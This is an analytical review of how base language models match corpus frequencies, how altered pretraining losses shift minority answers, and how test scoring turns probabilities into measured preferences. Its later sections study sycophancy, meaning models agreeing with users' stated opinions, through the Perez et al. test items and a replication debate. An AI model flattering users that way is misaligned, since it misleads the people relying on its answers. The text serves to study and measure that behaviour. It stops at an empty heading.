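Experiments with invented languages don't show how well models fit real text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested this directly on Pythia, a set of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. The empirical next-token distribution gives the share of a context's occurrences in the corpus that each token follows, which is the $p(k)$ of the previous section. Computing it requires searching the whole corpus for exact matches of the context, which a purpose-built index makes practical.

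Most passages of any length occur only once in the corpus, so a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of them. Izzo instead grouped contexts by length and number of occurrences and drew equal numbers from each group where the corpus held enough, for a total of about 84,000. The model's probabilities almost perfectly matched the corpus frequencies for 20% of these contexts, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056. Because the sample was built to be varied, this result does not show that the match is as close for 20% of all text. The match generally improved with model size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

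Individual contexts show more than the average. These come from the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Context | Occurrences | Entropy in corpus (nats) | Entropy of model (nats) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ref-type="supplementary-` | 6,402,143 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| `-type="table-fn` | 5,380,615 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| `@Expose private String` | 14,151 | 5.74 | 6.91 | 0.79 |
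| "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" | 1 | 0.00 | 6.15 | 1.00 |

The second context, a piece of markup for table footnotes, is the most similar of these to the money question. Its entropy of 0.52 nats is equivalent to that of a split of about 79/21. The continuation varies in the corpus, and the model reproduces that variation to within about one percentage point. A base model can evidently learn the share of a minority continuation very precisely, at least after five million examples.

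The model's apparent total failure on the last context is mostly an artefact of the phrase occurring only once. The empirical distribution therefore puts all the probability on the one word that followed, while the model spreads its probability over many plausible words. Similarly, if the money question occurred exactly twice in a corpus, there would be a 49% chance that both writers answered A, and a perfect model with a 70/30 split would then seem to be off by 0.3. In the worst-fitting tenth of contexts, the median number of occurrences was two.

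The third context is a fragment of program code that is followed by many different variable names. It occurs 14,151 times, so noise in the count can account for only a small part of its distance of 0.79. Izzo found the same pattern among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences. The model fitted them worse when their entropy was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Among frequent, high-entropy contexts, the model fitted longer ones better (a correlation of −0.70).

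Context length probably matters because models get little training on short contexts. Each training window holds 2,048 tokens, and only one prediction per window is made from exactly five tokens of context. A fragment of code nearly always follows other code that narrows down the next name, so the average loss hardly depends on what the model would predict from the fragment alone. Behaviour tests, too, usually present a short item with nothing before it. The ideal prediction for such an item is a mixture over all the documents it might have come from, and training does little to make that mixture accurate.

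Izzo also tested whether the narrow output layer, whose limits the previous section described, caused the mismatch. Izzo fitted a free-standing output layer, as narrow as that of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, directly to the empirical distributions. It came much closer to them than even the largest trained models did. So the layer's width does not explain the mismatch on these contexts, although fitting a layer to 84,000 contexts is easier than fitting one to a whole corpus.

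Chance in training explains some of the remaining mismatch. Two runs of the same model with different starting weights and document order end up with different predictions. For the 70-million-parameter model, the average difference between runs was larger than the model's average distance from the corpus. In the larger models Izzo compared, the difference between runs was smaller than the distance from the corpus, which leaves a shared bias that averaging over more runs would not remove.

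### People as the yardstick

A sentence that never occurs in the corpus has no empirical distribution to compare with a model's. Psychologists have long used another way to measure how predictable a word is, the cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. The share who give a particular word is its cloze probability. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared Pythia models with an existing set of human answers to 3,085 sentence openings, with at least 100 answers for each.

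The best-fitting model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people had chosen. Its probabilities were about right for words that everyone chose and words that almost nobody chose, but too low for words in between, a range that would include a 70% majority.

The scoring method cannot explain why the model generally underestimated how often people gave a word. Jacobs and Grobol scored only the first token of each human answer, so "wasp" may have counted as "was". But a word's first token is at least as probable as the whole word, so scoring whole words would have widened the gap. The general shortfall remained after the model's probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1 over the words people had given, although the model may then have slightly overestimated the most popular words. Larger models fit people better, but the largest tested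 had 2.8 billion parameters.

Jacobs and Grobol describe the pattern as apparent miscalibration. If that means the model failed to learn its data, the conclusion is too strong. The model was trained to predict the text of the Pile, and nobody measured what follows these openings there. The openings were written for experiments and are unlikely to occur in the corpus.

People's answers probably differ from corpus frequencies. For the opening "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people's five most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp", all of which finish the sentence. A writer can continue the sentence past the next word, and the third most likely continuation for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model was "new". In text, adjectives like this take up some of the probability that cloze answers give to nouns.

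People in a cloze task may also be choosing a good answer rather than sampling from everything they might write. Suppose 100 people each think "swarm" is 40% likely and "hive" 30% likely, and write down the likeliest word. The cloze probability of "swarm" is then 100%, not 40%. The same thing happens in Wagner and Abend's example of people guessing a coin toss. Smith and Levy, cited by Jacobs and Grobol, found that people's completions favour common words, and words related in meaning to the rest of the sentence, more than corpus statistics would predict.

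When a base model's answers differ from those in a survey, the model may fit its training text poorly, or the people who wrote that text may differ from the people surveyed. Comparing the answers cannot by itself distinguish between these explanations.

### How the match develops during training

Models learn simple frequencies before they learn what a context implies. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed this process through 1,418 checkpoints. Their models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV. They tested the models on ordinary English words in sentences that did not appear in the training data.

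For each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the model's log probability for a word from three simple quantities: how common the word is overall, how similar it is in meaning to the words before it, and its 5-gram probability, or how often it follows the preceding four words. When that four-word sequence was too rare, they used shorter sequences.

All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to depend strongly on overall word frequency. At the peak of this phase, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in log probability, depending on the model. Then the influence of word frequency fell and that of the 5-gram probability rose, before the changes slowed. At the end of training, the three quantities still explained at least half of the variation, and the larger models had moved furthest from plain word frequency.

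Very early in training, a model would give "B" on the money question a probability roughly equal to the token's overall frequency in English. Somewhat later, the probability would depend on how often "B" follows "Answer: (". The content of the question would have much effect only after that. A test of a small or briefly trained model may therefore measure how common the answer label is, even though the output looks like a preference.

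Traces of the early phase remain. Michaelov and colleagues found that fully trained models still gave common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities warranted. Ranga and colleagues' number model similarly gave "one" too much probability. The regression measures association, though, so it doesn't show how large the error is for any given word. For example, if a model's log probabilities were all half their correct values, they would still correlate perfectly with those values.

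### Which distributions can a model produce at all?

A mismatch may also arise because some distributions are hard for a network to output, whatever its data. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) looked for such distributions by constructing targets over the whole vocabulary and searching for a prompt that would make a model output each one, with its weights fixed. In the most flexible version, the prompt was five vectors that didn't have to correspond to real words. They measured difficulty by the lowest KL divergence the search could reach. They tested GPT-2, two Llama 3 models and Falcon-7B.

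Target distributions with very low or very high entropy were easier to reach than those in between. At medium entropy, targets were easier when one or a few tokens had far more probability than the rest. Distributions produced by a language model were easier than random ones of the same entropy, even when they came from a different model or when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the tokens.

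Wang and colleagues repeated the search with randomly initialised networks and found a curve of the same shape. Pretraining on examples that each have only one correct next token therefore did not cause it. They suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax, but did not establish which.

The 70/30 split in the money question is easy for a network to output. Its entropy is 0.88 bits, while even a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens allows up to 13.3 bits, and the search matched low-entropy targets almost perfectly. The code fragment that Izzo's model fitted so badly has an entropy of 8.3 bits, much nearer the middle of the scale, and the architecture may contribute to errors of that kind. The evidence for this is indirect, because Wang and colleagues used artificial targets and tuned vectors instead of real contexts. Izzo's free-standing output layer could also represent the natural distributions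 well, so any architectural cause may lie before that layer.

### What the average loss hides

Developers mostly track pretraining by the average loss over held-out text, which can stay the same while minority answers disappear. Suppose contexts like the money question account for 1% of tokens, and a model moves from 70/30 to 99/1 on all of them. The loss on those tokens rises by 0.778 nats, but the overall average rises by only 0.008. If the model also gives the correct token 0.8% more probability everywhere else (for example, 0.504 instead of 0.500), the average does not change.

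Izzo saw a milder version of this in real models. At single checkpoints of the 410-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, predictions after short contexts collapsed onto one meaningless token. Short contexts make up so little of the training data that someone watching only the average loss could miss this collapse.

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, propose reporting percentiles of the loss as well as the mean. In one experiment, they trained small models on children's stories by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. Some students learned from all of the teacher's probabilities, and others only from those of its five most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to 1.

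Compared with full distillation, the five-token version lowered the median loss from 0.632 to 0.525 nats but raised the mean from 1.489 to 1.708. The 95th percentile rose from 5.73 to 7.82, which means the student gave the token at that percentile a probability of about 0.04% instead of 0.3%. The student had become better at predicting typical tokens and much worse at predicting unusual ones. The moderate rise in the mean combines these two changes, and a model that was slightly worse at everything could have produced the same rise.

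Another language model rated the five-token student's stories higher, at 2.06 out of 5 against 1.92. Guo and colleagues conclude that the median can be a better guide to quality than the mean. But the median is a poor guide to minority answers, because it improved while the student was losing the teacher's less likely continuations. The upper percentiles are more useful for tracking those answers.

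The three measures rarely conflict in ordinary training. Among models trained from scratch on the same stories, differing only in size, learning rate and length of training, the mean and the median agreed on the better checkpoint in 96% of pairs, compared with only 51% among the distilled students and their teacher. A lower average loss in ordinary pretraining is decent evidence of a better fit overall, but average loss can rank two checkpoints correctly even when both give B far less than 30%.

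## What happens to minority answers when the pretraining loss is changed?

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, but other losses can be lowest at different probabilities. On the money question, some alternatives would raise B from 30% to 38% even in a model that fits its training text perfectly, and others would cut it to 18%. Wu and colleagues tested several changes to the loss in pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens. Their changes should barely move B, but the resulting models had clearly different entropies.

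### Rewards for right and wrong tokens

Wu and colleagues start from the reward of $1/q$ that cross-entropy in effect pays for a matching token of probability $q$, and add an exponent to it:

$$r(q) = \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{(1-q)^{\beta}}$$

At β = 0 the exponent is 1 and the rule is ordinary cross-entropy. A negative β increases the reward for a match and a positive β reduces it, mostly at middling probabilities:

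| Probability of the matching token | β = −0.25 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.73 | 3.33 | 2.74 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 100 | 98 |

They also assign rewards to wrong tokens, which earn nothing under cross-entropy. One version gives a wrong token +0.1 if it is among the model's 100 most likely tokens, which is meant to keep some probability on plausible alternatives. Another gives a wrong token −0.1 if it is outside the top 100, to push probability out of the tail. Both versions keep β at 0.

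### Where training comes to rest

The effect on B in a perfectly fitted model follows from a short calculation. Let $p(k)$ be the share of the text that continues with token $k$, and set the rewards for wrong tokens to zero for now. A sampled token $k$ matches the text with probability $p(k)$, so it earns $p(k)\,r(q(k))$ on average. Training changes the logit of $k$ in proportion to

$$q(k)\Big[\,p(k)\,r(q(k)) - \sum_j q(j)\,p(j)\,r(q(j))\Big]$$

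The sum is the model's average reward. Tokens whose data frequency times reward is above this average gain probability, and those below it lose probability. The probabilities stop changing when this product is the same for every token that still has nonzero probability. With $r = 1/q$, the product is $p(k)/q(k)$, so the model's probabilities match the data frequencies when it is constant.

For the money question, the condition is $0.7\,r(q(A)) = 0.3\,r(q(B))$. Solving it numerically gives A a probability of 0.703 at β = −0.25 and 0.708 at β = 0.5. Both settings shift probability slightly towards the majority answer, although one is supposed to sharpen the distribution and the other to flatten it.

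The two settings have opposite effects when the minority is split into many small answers. Suppose 70% of writers give one answer and thirty other answers get 1% each. The majority answer falls to about 67% at β = 0.5 and rises to about 72% at β = −0.25. In the table of rewards, a positive β cuts the reward at 0.70 by 15% but the reward at 0.01 by only 2%, so the rare answers gain relative to the majority answer. A two-way split barely changes because the rewards at 0.70 and 0.30 fall by similar proportions.

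These shifts are limited. Compared with cross-entropy, β = −0.25 raises any reward by at most 14%, and β = 0.5 lowers it by at most 19%. Once training settles, the odds between any two answers therefore differ from the odds in the text by a factor of at most 1.14 at β = −0.25 and 1.23 at β = 0.5. These factors can compound over a long reply. A reply that contains a 1% option instead of a 70% favourite at ten points would become 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.5, and less than half as likely at β = −0.25.

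The rewards for wrong tokens change the condition by adding $(1-p(k))\lambda$ to token $k$'s reward, where λ is the reward for a wrong token of that rank. A reward of +0.1 for high-ranked wrong tokens raises B from 30.0% to 30.9%, because B is the wrong token more often than A. The penalty on low-ranked tokens leaves the money question at 70/30, since both answers are in the top 100. An answer outside the top 100 loses up to 9% of its probability.

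The β rule depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. When there are more than two possible answers, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule of that kind, so some departure from the data was unavoidable.

### Perplexity and entropy in the trained models

Wu and colleagues trained dense models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and mixture-of-experts models with 5, 10 and 20 billion, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell to similarly low values under every setting, but entropy was clearly lower at β = −0.25 than under cross-entropy, and higher at β = 0.5.

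Two-way splits cannot explain the higher entropy at β = 0.5, because their resting point at that value is slightly sharper than the data. Contexts with one favourite and many rare alternatives could explain it. In the example with thirty alternatives, the entropy at the resting point rises from 1.63 to 1.76 nats at β = 0.5 and falls to 1.53 at β = −0.25. The shift at β = 0.5 adds only about 0.002 nats to the cross-entropy loss, or 0.2% to the perplexity. Because the loss changes much less than the entropy near the loss's minimum, similar perplexities do not show that the models share an optimum.

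The course of training may matter as well. Wu and colleagues say that larger rewards produce larger updates, which concentrate probability on the observed token, but the size of the rewards alone is a weak explanation. Doubling every reward would leave the resting point unchanged and act like a higher learning rate, and their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size. β could instead matter because it changes the relative weight of different predictions. No real model fits every context, so changing these relative weights also changes where the remaining errors fall.

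Their experiments don't separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by counting how often each continuation follows common contexts in the corpus, as Izzo did for Pythia, and comparing those frequencies with each model's probabilities. If the optimum is responsible, the probabilities should stay close to the true frequencies when a context has only two continuations. When the most common continuation has many rare alternatives, its probability should drift in the predicted direction. Until someone does this, higher average entropy is poor evidence that a model gives B more than 30%.

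### What reinforcement learning did with the different models

The researchers then trained the 4-, 10- and 20-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning material, followed by 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled 128 solutions to each problem in six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of a single solution, then Pass@64, the estimated chance that at least one of 64 solutions is correct. Both are percentages averaged over the six benchmarks.

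| Pretraining rule | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.5 / 51.0 | 14.4 / 47.5 | 34.8 / 65.6 |
| β = −0.25 | 21.3 / 50.4 | 16.2 / 50.8 | 36.1 / 67.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 21.4 / 50.1 | 14.5 / 49.6 | 32.4 / 68.0 |
| −0.1 for low-ranked wrong tokens | 21.3 / 51.2 | 16.5 / 49.9 | 36.0 / 67.6 |
| +0.1 for high-ranked wrong tokens | 21.2 / 50.3 | 14.7 / 49.4 | 34.1 / 64.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that pretraining for precision gives reinforcement learning a better starting point than pretraining for high entropy. The average accuracies of the two larger models support this. β = −0.25 and the tail penalty both beat cross-entropy by more than a point, and the high-entropy setting (β = 0.5) was the worst of the five at 20 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter results do not support the conclusion, because β = 0.5 tied with β = −0.25.

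Pass@64 is the more interesting measure for minority answers, but it is noisier. A model that solves a problem in only 3% of attempts has an 86% chance of solving it at least once in 64, so a high Pass@64 can come from correct answers that the model rarely gives. At 20 billion parameters, β = 0.5 had the lowest average accuracy and the highest Pass@64. That would fit a model that keeps more probability on unusual solutions, but its lead over β = −0.25 is half a point, and its own score rose by 1.8 points between its last two checkpoints. The tables give only one run per setting, which isn't enough to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

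With the higher β, entropy started high but collapsed early in reinforcement learning, and the models' solutions became much shorter.

### Focal loss

Computer-vision researchers introduced focal loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where easy background examples far outnumber the rest. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by $(1-q)^\gamma$, which shrinks the loss on tokens the model already predicts well. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that for any γ above zero, the probabilities that minimize focal loss generally differ from the data distribution but rank the answers in the same order. A perfectly fitted model would therefore still give A a higher probability than B, and its majority-count score would be the same as under cross-entropy.

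The probabilities themselves change a great deal. At γ = 1, the expected loss on the money question is $-0.7(1-a)\ln a - 0.3\,a\ln(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability of A. This loss is lowest at $a$ = 0.617, so B rises from 30% to 38%. On a question that splits 99/1, the rare answer rises from 1% to 7.3%, more than seven times its share of the text. Treating that probability as the frequency of a belief among writers would greatly overestimate how common the belief is.

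Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that focal loss can also err in the other direction. For γ = 1, their general result implies that a model that minimises the loss understates the probability of the most popular answer when it assigns that answer more than about 37%, and overstates it when it assigns less than about 14%. Minority answers therefore gain probability in contexts with a clear favourite, but their combined probability falls where no answer is popular.

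In principle, a closed-form formula can recover the true probabilities from those that minimise the loss. For γ = 1, dividing each probability $q$ by $1-q-q\ln q$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 turns 61.7/38.3 back into 70/30. The formula assumes that the model has reached the minimum. In practice, other researchers have found that focal loss gives image classifiers more reliable probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute this to the loss offsetting deep networks' tendency to be overconfident.

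### MiLe Loss

In *MiLe Loss*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried focal loss on language models and objected to how it identifies difficult tokens. After "I like playing", the words "basketball", "football" and "golf" are all reasonable, so even a model that has learned the context perfectly gives each a modest probability. Focal loss therefore treats whichever word occurs as difficult. MiLe Loss instead multiplies cross-entropy by $(1+H(q))^\gamma$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the model's full predicted distribution.

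Whether this moves the optimum depends on whether training treats the multiplier as a fixed weight, which the published formula doesn't specify. If it does, every possible next token in a context has the same weight, so the optimum is still 70/30 and the loss only shifts effort towards uncertain contexts. If training also differentiates the multiplier, the model can lower its loss by lowering its entropy. At γ = 1 the best split on the money question becomes 79/21, so B would lose almost a third of its probability, even though the loss was designed to help neglected tokens.

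Su and colleagues trained models of 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. The largest model's perplexity was 5.473 under cross-entropy, 5.467 at γ = 0.5, 5.492 at γ = 1 and 6.317 at γ = 5. At γ = 1, perplexity hardly changed on common tokens and fell noticeably on rarer ones. With five worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy on eight common-sense benchmarks was 59.7% with MiLe Loss, 58.7% with cross-entropy and 58.5% with focal loss.

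Lower perplexity on rare tokens is weak evidence about what happens to minority answers, because a minority answer need not be a rare token. "B" is a common token, even though it is the less popular answer to the money question. Conversely, a rare token such as the name of an obscure town can be the only sensible continuation of a sentence.

### Mixing in reverse KL or total variation distance

Other losses add reverse KL or total variation distance to cross-entropy, to discourage continuations that no writer would produce. Both quantities are zero when the model's distribution matches the data's, so adding the exact value of either leaves the optimum at 70/30. But calculating them exactly requires the data's probability for every token. In distillation, a teacher model can supply these probabilities, but a corpus provides only one continuation at a time.

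The usual shortcuts for these losses change the optimum. Reverse KL is the reversed cross-entropy, $-\sum_k q(k)\ln p(k)$, minus the model's entropy. A loss that averages ordinary and reversed cross-entropy but omits the entropy term has its minimum at 82/18. The shortcut for total variation distance compares the model with the single observed token, which gives $1-q$, where $q$ is the model's probability for that token. On average this is the chance of a wrong guess, which is lowest when the model always answers A. Adding this term to cross-entropy with equal weight puts the optimum at 77/23.

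The calculations for a 1% answer show how differently the losses treat something rare:

| Loss | A 30% answer becomes | A 1% answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30% | 1.0% |
| β = −0.25 or β = 0.5 | 29–30% | 1.0% |
| +0.1 for high-ranked wrong tokens | 31% | 1.1% |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 38% | 7.3% |
| MiLe Loss, γ = 1, fixed multiplier | 30% | 1.0% |
| MiLe Loss, γ = 1, multiplier differentiated | 21% | 0.8% |
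| Cross-entropy plus the observed-token form of total variation | 23% | 0.5% |
| Average of ordinary and reversed cross-entropy | 18% | 0.2% |

All of these values assume two possible answers and a model free to fit them.

### Does a low loss leave enough probability for later training?

Developers who change the loss mostly want a better starting point for later training, which can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes produces. Chen and colleagues study this through Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one that scores highest. They prove that it succeeds when the model has good coverage, meaning that few of the data's replies are N or more times less likely under the model than in the data. They also prove that it can fail without good coverage.

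Low cross-entropy does not ensure good coverage at any practical number of samples N. The uncovered share is at most the KL divergence over whole replies divided by $\ln(N/e)$, and that divergence usually grows with reply length. Even a small excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. For the bound to guarantee that no more than 10% is uncovered, N would have to be about $10^{22}$.

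Models usually do much better than this worst case, which Chen and colleagues explain with their theorem that coverage improves faster than cross-entropy as data grow. In a graph-reasoning task, however, coverage sometimes got worse even though KL divergence improved throughout training, and coverage was the better predictor of Best-of-N success when N was large. Choosing checkpoints through a tournament designed to favour coverage gave better Best-of-N results than choosing those with the lowest KL divergence.

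Good coverage of the text as a whole protects a minority answer less than a majority one. Suppose 10% of the replies in the text solve a problem correctly and 2% of all replies are uncovered. In the worst case, all the uncovered replies are correct solutions, so a fifth of the correct solutions are uncovered. If only 1% of replies were correct, all of them could be uncovered.

A sharper distribution need not cover fewer correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the 20-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained at β = −0.25 averaged 66.8% on Pass@64 across four mathematics benchmarks, against 63.1% with cross-entropy and 64.8% at β = 0.5. But the money question, unlike a mathematics problem, has no correct answer, and none of these four papers measures how a changed loss affects minority opinions or unwanted conduct. Anyone with the trained models could easily measure this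 by running the same behaviour test on versions that differ only in the loss.

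## How does the scoring of a behaviour test turn probabilities into a preference?

A behaviour test gives one probability per item, and researchers combine hundreds of these into a single score. Two common ways of combining them can give very different scores for the same model. In 2023, the choice of method looked like a possible reason why one company's base models seemed to flatter their users while another's did not.

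### Two scores from the same probabilities

Suppose a test has $N$ items with two options each. Let $q_i$ be the model's probability for the tested answer on item $i$, rescaled so that the two options sum to 1. The average-probability score is the mean of these probabilities:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

The majority-count score is the share of items on which the tested answer is the likelier one:

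$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[q_i > \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Three invented models show how far apart the scores can be:

| Probability of the tested answer | Average-probability score | Majority-count score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% on every item | 55% | 100% |
| 90% on a tenth of items, 45% on the rest | 49.5% | 10% |
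| 30% on every item, as on the money question | 30% | 0% |

The first model slightly prefers the behaviour on every item, so its majority-count score makes it look as if the model always behaves that way. The second has a strong preference on a few items, but its average barely shows it.

The majority-count score and the average probability constrain each other only loosely. If the tested answer is more likely on a share $M$ of items, its average probability must lie between $M/2$ and $(1+M)/2$. A majority-count score of 75% is therefore compatible with any average from 37.5% to 87.5%.

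If the first letter determines the reply, the average-probability score is the expected share of replies that show the behaviour when software samples one reply per item at a temperature of 1. The majority-count score is that share under greedy decoding. Temperatures between 0 and 1 give shares between the two scores. The model that gives the behaviour a probability of 55% on every item would show it in 60% of replies at a temperature of 0.5 and in 88% at 0.1.

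### The original sycophancy test

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write test items and ran them on models built by the AI company Anthropic. In the sycophancy items, a user gives a short biography, states or implies an opinion, and asks a question with lettered answers. For example, Alice, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), rejects the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees with it. "Disagree" counts as sycophantic because it matches her view.

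*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes the test's three sets of items, which draw on a survey of philosophers, a survey of NLP researchers and a political quiz from the Pew Research Center. In a sample of 300 political items, 141 users were conservative and 159 were liberal. This balance matters because the test never asks the question without the user's biography. A model that ignored the user and always gave the liberal answer would match 53% of these users, so a score close to 50% shows little or no influence from the user.

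Perez and colleagues used the majority-count score. In their plot, the largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, scored roughly 75% on the political items. Scores rose with model size, and sycophancy was visible from 22 billion parameters upwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. They suggested that base models learned the pattern from internet discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

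### A replication with a different result

A pseudonymous writer on language models, nostalgebraist, found the base-model result startling. The prompt labels the two speakers "Human" and "Assistant" but contains no other information about the assistant, so a well-calibrated model should be unsure whether the assistant will agree.

Soon after the paper appeared, nostalgebraist ran random subsets of the NLP items on OpenAI models and averaged the probability of the matching answer:

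| Model | Training | Average-probability score |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48% |
| davinci | Base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised fine-tuning | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | A variant of supervised fine-tuning | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | The same variant | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 93% |

In a cleaner rerun in 2023, davinci scored 53.7% and davinci-002, a newly released base model, scored 53.5%. Leo Gao of OpenAI later reported 56.7% for the unreleased base version of GPT-4, on 1,000 items. If sycophancy in base models grew steeply with size, GPT-4's base model should have scored much higher. Two of the post-trained models scored above 90%, so the test can detect sycophancy.

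Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM base models with at least 62 billion parameters also agreed with users, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) note in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. As in Anthropic's base models, this sycophancy grew with scale.

### Did the scoring explain the gap?

Perez replied that the two studies had used different scores. A base model might favour the matching answer on most items, but only slightly, because cross-entropy is a mode-covering loss. The same behaviour could then produce both an average near 54% and a high majority count, as in the invented model with 55% on every item.

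The proposal is reasonable, though the loss alone does not imply a small lead. Whether to expect one depends on how often people in the training text agree with the first speaker. If 90% of the relevant text agreed, a well-fitted model would have a large lead.

To test this suggestion, nostalgebraist added the majority-count score to the analysis and found results very similar to the averages. The scoring therefore did not explain the gap, at least for the prompts in the replication. The result also rules out a small preference in the same direction on every item, which would have pushed the majority count close to 100%. The probabilities must have varied widely across items, with nearly as many below one half as above it.

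A preference for one letter could produce this pattern. Suppose a model's log-odds favour "A" by 1.4 whatever the question, and favour the user's answer by 0.3. The model gives the user's answer a probability of 85% when that answer is A and 25% when it is B. If the matching answers are evenly divided between the letters, the average probability is 55% and the majority count is 50%. Without the letter bias, the same preference for the user's answer would give an average of 57% and a majority count of 100%. In the sample of 300 NLP items, the matching answer was A in 163 cases and B in 137, so a model that always preferred A would have a majority count of 54%.

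### The prompt wording

Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompts for the NLP items began the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", while nostalgebraist's began it with the open bracket. Adding Anthropic's wording raised davinci's average from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's from 53.5% to 52.6%, but neither change comes close to closing the gap.

But the confidence intervals changed much more than the averages:

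| Model and wording | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| davinci, bracket only | 53.7% | 51.2–56.4% |
| davinci, Anthropic's wording | 56.7% | 56.0–57.5% |
| davinci-002, bracket only | 53.5% | 51.3–55.8% |
| davinci-002, Anthropic's wording | 52.6% | 52.3–53.0% |

The original runs used about 400 items per model. With that many items, the first interval implies that davinci's probabilities had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points across items. If the second run used as many, the standard deviation fell to about 8 points for davinci, and from 23 to less than 4 for davinci-002.

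With such a small spread, the choice of score matters again. If the probabilities followed a bell curve, the majority count under Anthropic's wording would be about 81% for davinci and 77% for davinci-002, compared with 56% for both with the bracket alone. That would make Perez's explanation much stronger than the original rescoring suggested. Larger samples could instead explain the narrower intervals, but the reruns would have needed about 12 times as many items for davinci and 41 times as many for davinci-002. The exchange reports only averages for the new wording, so the effect of changing wording and scoring together remains unknown.

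### Training data, format and persona

Another explanation was that Anthropic's "base" model had already learned to imitate a polite, helpful assistant. An earlier Anthropic training procedure included such a step before reinforcement learning, but Perez said the models in this paper had not gone through it.

The companies' training data could still differ. Agreement is common on some websites and argument on others, so two models could each match their own corpus and give different answers to Alice. This explanation fits the theory of pretraining well, but outsiders cannot check it without both corpora.

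The effects of the format and the persona it suggests are harder to separate from those of the training data. A base model uses the labels "Human" and "Assistant" to infer what kind of document it is continuing. If its corpus contains many transcripts of agreeable chatbots, the labels are evidence that this assistant will also agree. Corpora collected since late 2023 contain many conversations with ChatGPT, so a recent base model can learn to reproduce the behaviour of an earlier post-trained model. A high score for a recent base model is therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn from ordinary human text.

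### Two readings of a base model's score

Suppose a base model assigns the user's answer an average probability of 75%. This could mean that the model tends towards sycophancy, but nostalgebraist objected that a base model can imitate many kinds of speaker, including some who would never agree with the user. The tendency would then belong to the assistant character that the prompt suggests.

Perez interpreted the test similarly. He argued that, because the prompt is so bare, the model's probabilities average over the assistants it could be simulating. The test would then measure what fraction of those assistants show the behaviour. He found a high fraction concerning because nobody had asked for such an assistant, but he acknowledged that a single basic prompt was not conclusive.

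This reading requires the average-probability score, not the majority count that the paper used. If 55% of simulated assistants agree with the user on each item, the majority count is 100%, but this does not mean that all simulated assistants are sycophantic, or even that most are strongly so. A high majority count also does not show that the model is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model produces one whenever slightly more than half of the relevant speakers agree on most items.

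Even the average does not show whether 55% of assistants always agree or every assistant agrees 55% of the time. Putting several items into one conversation would help distinguish these cases, because a model that mixes over speakers should answer consistently throughout the conversation.

The readings also imply different results for new prompts. A tendency that belongs to the model should persist across many formats. If the score mainly describes simulated assistants, it should change when the prompt suggests a different kind of document. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They added a cue such as "I think the answer is B" to questions with a correct answer and counted how often models switched to the wrong option named in the cue. On items where a post-trained model switched, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question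 raised the switching rate of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 22% to 69%, without further training.

The role labels seem to have mattered more than the words. On questions the base model could answer without a cue in either format, it switched on 46% when the eight texts had chat roles and on none when the same texts were plain question-answer pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and another control left it unclear whether the role labels alone were enough. Still, the large effect of format makes it hard to treat a score from one prompt as a fixed property of a base model.

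### The same items on newer base models

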